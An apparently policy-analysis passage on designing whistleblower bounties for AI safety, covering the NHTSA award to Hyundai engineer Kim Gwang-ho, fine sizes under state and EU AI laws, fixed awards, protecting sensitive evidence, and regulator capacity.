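The closest existing bounty program for safety covers cars. In December 2015, Congress allowed the Department of Transportation to pay employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealers who report serious safety defects or violations. The award percentages and the $1 million threshold match the SEC's, but the department has more freedom to pay nothing. If the company has an internal reporting system that protects against retaliation, an employee generally has to use it first unless there is good reason not to.

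In 2016, Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea, told the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the company was not properly dealing with engines that could seize up and catch fire. Hyundai fired him and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In November 2020, Hyundai and its affiliate Kia agreed to penalties that NHTSA valued at $210 million. About $81 million of this was cash for the government, and the rest was money the companies had to spend on safety or would owe only if they broke the agreement. A year later, NHTSA paid Kim more than $24 million, or 30% of the cash, in its first whistleblower award.

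American law requires a carmaker to tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a vehicle has a safety defect, and then to recall it. Kim therefore did not have to show that Hyundai had broken a technical standard for engines. NHTSA alleged that Hyundai and Kia had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given it inaccurate information about the recalls, which would be violations even if the engine fault itself was an honest mistake.

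This is encouraging for AI because Kim received a large award for technical information about a physical danger. But it is only one case, the award came five years after his report, and NHTSA did not finish its detailed rules until December 2024, more than seven years later than Congress wanted. Investigators can also count the burnt cars and warranty claims that engine failures leave, but they may have no comparable evidence that a model might help someone build a weapon until someone uses it to build one.

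### What a share of the fine would be worth

Copying the SEC's percentages would achieve little under the American AI laws, because the fines are too small. New York's RAISE Act caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, so a 10% to 30% share of the maximum fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. If New York also copied the SEC's requirement that sanctions exceed $1 million, the employee would get nothing for a first violation.

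| Money collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (New York's maximum for a first violation) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| $3 million (Illinois's maximum for a later violation) | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| $81 million (cash from Hyundai and Kia) | $8.1 million | $24.3 million |
| $300 million (3% of an invented turnover of $10 billion) | $30 million | $90 million |

Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Even if an award were certain, the fine would have to be about $6.7 million for a 30% share to match that amount, or $20 million for a 10% share.

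Awards are far from certain, so they may have to be large to offset the risk of reporting. In the reporting inequality, suppose an employee has a 50% chance of losing $2 million in equity and a 5% chance of winning an award. The expected loss is $1 million, so the award would have to be $20 million to balance it, ignoring any moral value the employee places on reporting. A cautious employee would want more. A $20 million award requires a fine of about $67 million if the employee receives 30% of it, or $200 million if the employee receives 10%.

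The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. Even a 10% share of that fine would be worth $1.5 million on average at the same 5% chance. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the fine were $30 million, the average value would be $150,000 to $450,000, well below the expected loss.

Kokotajlo took the risk of speaking out with no award on offer, so he evidently placed a high moral value on doing so. A bounty is meant for colleagues who have the same information but are less inclined to share it. A $100,000 award might do little to persuade a researcher whose shares are worth millions, and research on crowding out suggests that small payments may deter people who would have reported for free.

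### When no law is broken or no fine follows

The objection that many AI dangers break no law is strong, because an SEC-style bounty pays only after a successful enforcement action. But the car safety law suggests that a legislature that cannot define a safe model can still require developers to tell a regulator promptly about certain facts, such as a test result above a set level, a serious incident, or a decision to release a model without completing a promised test. An employee could then report a company that failed to disclose them.

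California, New York and Illinois already have some disclosure duties, so lawmakers could widen these instead of creating new ones. The wording would be difficult because a broad duty would bring the regulator too many trivial reports, while a narrow one would let a company avoid disclosure by not running tests that might give bad results. Requiring certain tests would solve the second problem, but someone would have to update the list of tests as models improve.

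A reporting duty does not help if the fine is tiny. Lawmakers could raise the fines or stop tying the award to them. Suppose an agency paid a fixed $2 million whenever it confirmed that a developer had concealed a serious danger, even if no fine followed. If a well-informed employee had a 50% chance of getting the award, it would be worth $1 million on average, which equals the expected loss in the example above. Ten such awards would cost $20 million, which a levy on developers could cover.

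With fixed awards, the agency would have to judge how serious a danger was, perhaps before anyone had been hurt, and companies would dispute its judgement. It might also become stingy, as the SEC did with its old discretionary bounty for insider trading. The law would therefore need to set out what earns an award and guarantee a minimum. With a fixed sum, though, an employee gains nothing by waiting for the violation to grow.

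### Acting before the harm

Financial regulators can often return some of the money that investors lose to fraud. But if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, no later penalty can undo the harm, and a large enough disaster could leave the developer without the money to pay a fine or a whistleblower award.

The delays in existing programs would be a serious problem for AI. Kim waited five years for his award, and successful False Claims Act whistleblowers waited four on average. METR's benchmark analysis implies that Anthropic's models improved as much in the past year as they previously did in about two. By the time an employee received an SEC-style award for reporting a dangerous model, the developer would probably have replaced it several times.

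An agency could pay part of an award once it had confirmed the information, and the rest if a case succeeded. Early payment would help employees who lose their jobs and need income immediately. It would not stop the harm unless the agency could also act quickly, for example by delaying a release while evaluators repeat a test. Some of the bills in Congress would give a federal regulator power to block dangerous models, which would make tips to that regulator much more valuable.

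### Keeping secrets safe

A bounty might tempt employees to copy far more than they need. Evidence of a dangerous model could include instructions for making a weapon, details of a company's security, or research methods that would help a rival. In the worst case, someone might copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and take them as proof. An agency that collected such material would become a target for spies.

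The agency could limit this by at first accepting only a description. An employee might report that a named test took place on a certain date, that the result was above the danger level, and that the published report left it out. Officials with security clearance could then order the company to show them the records on its own premises. The law could protect disclosures to those officials but not to the public, and bar awards to anyone who unnecessarily took model weights or weapon instructions.

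Cleared officials could also read what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. They could check whether the redactions protected sensitive research or mainly the company's reputation, without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

A clear legal channel would make it easier to distinguish reporting from leaking. In the OpenAI dispute, the two sides disagree about which one took place. Some companies would still object, as Hyundai did when it accused Kim of leaking trade secrets even though he had gone to a government regulator.

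### Trust inside safety teams

Bounties could damage trust within the teams they rely on. Safety researchers need colleagues to show them unfinished models and admit mistakes. If colleagues suspect a researcher could earn millions by reporting them, they may share less and write less down. OpenAI defended its dismissals by saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

The evidence from finance is mixed. Larger rewards under the False Claims Act did not measurably reduce internal reporting, but foreign companies covered by the SEC program responded by employing fewer accountants in the United States. A developer might respond to a bounty similarly, by hiring fewer safety researchers in places where the law protects them or by sharing sensitive results with fewer people. That would give both evaluators and potential whistleblowers less information.

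Beri and Baker also warn that companies might use a very generous whistleblower program as a reason to resist audits, and therefore suggest introducing one gradually. They think people such as auditors, who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing, might need smaller rewards. The SEC partly deals with this by generally making compliance staff wait 120 days after an internal report before they can qualify for an award.

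A similar rule for AI safety staff would need a much shorter wait, perhaps a week or two for most problems and no wait when a release is imminent. Making these staff ineligible for bounties would protect trust within the team, but it would also exclude the people most likely to know that a company had skipped a test or ignored its result.

### Who would read the tips

A bounty program for AI would need an agency that could understand tips and act on them, which the SEC failed to do with Markopolos's memo on Madoff. A tip about a model could be harder to understand. Officials might have to decide whether a change to a training run was routine or had hidden a dangerous ability, while also sorting through AI-written complaints.

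The agency would compete for staff with the companies it watched. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Altman that Meta offered several OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. No government will match that, but the agency would not need the most sought-after researchers to check whether a test took place. A small team of engineers and investigators could do much of the work if it had the power to demand records and question witnesses.

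For harder cases, the agency could hire outside evaluators to test the model. This would combine an employee's knowledge of where to look with an evaluator's ability to measure what the model does. But a developer might refuse to invite back an evaluator that had helped investigate it, so the agency would also need the power to order access.
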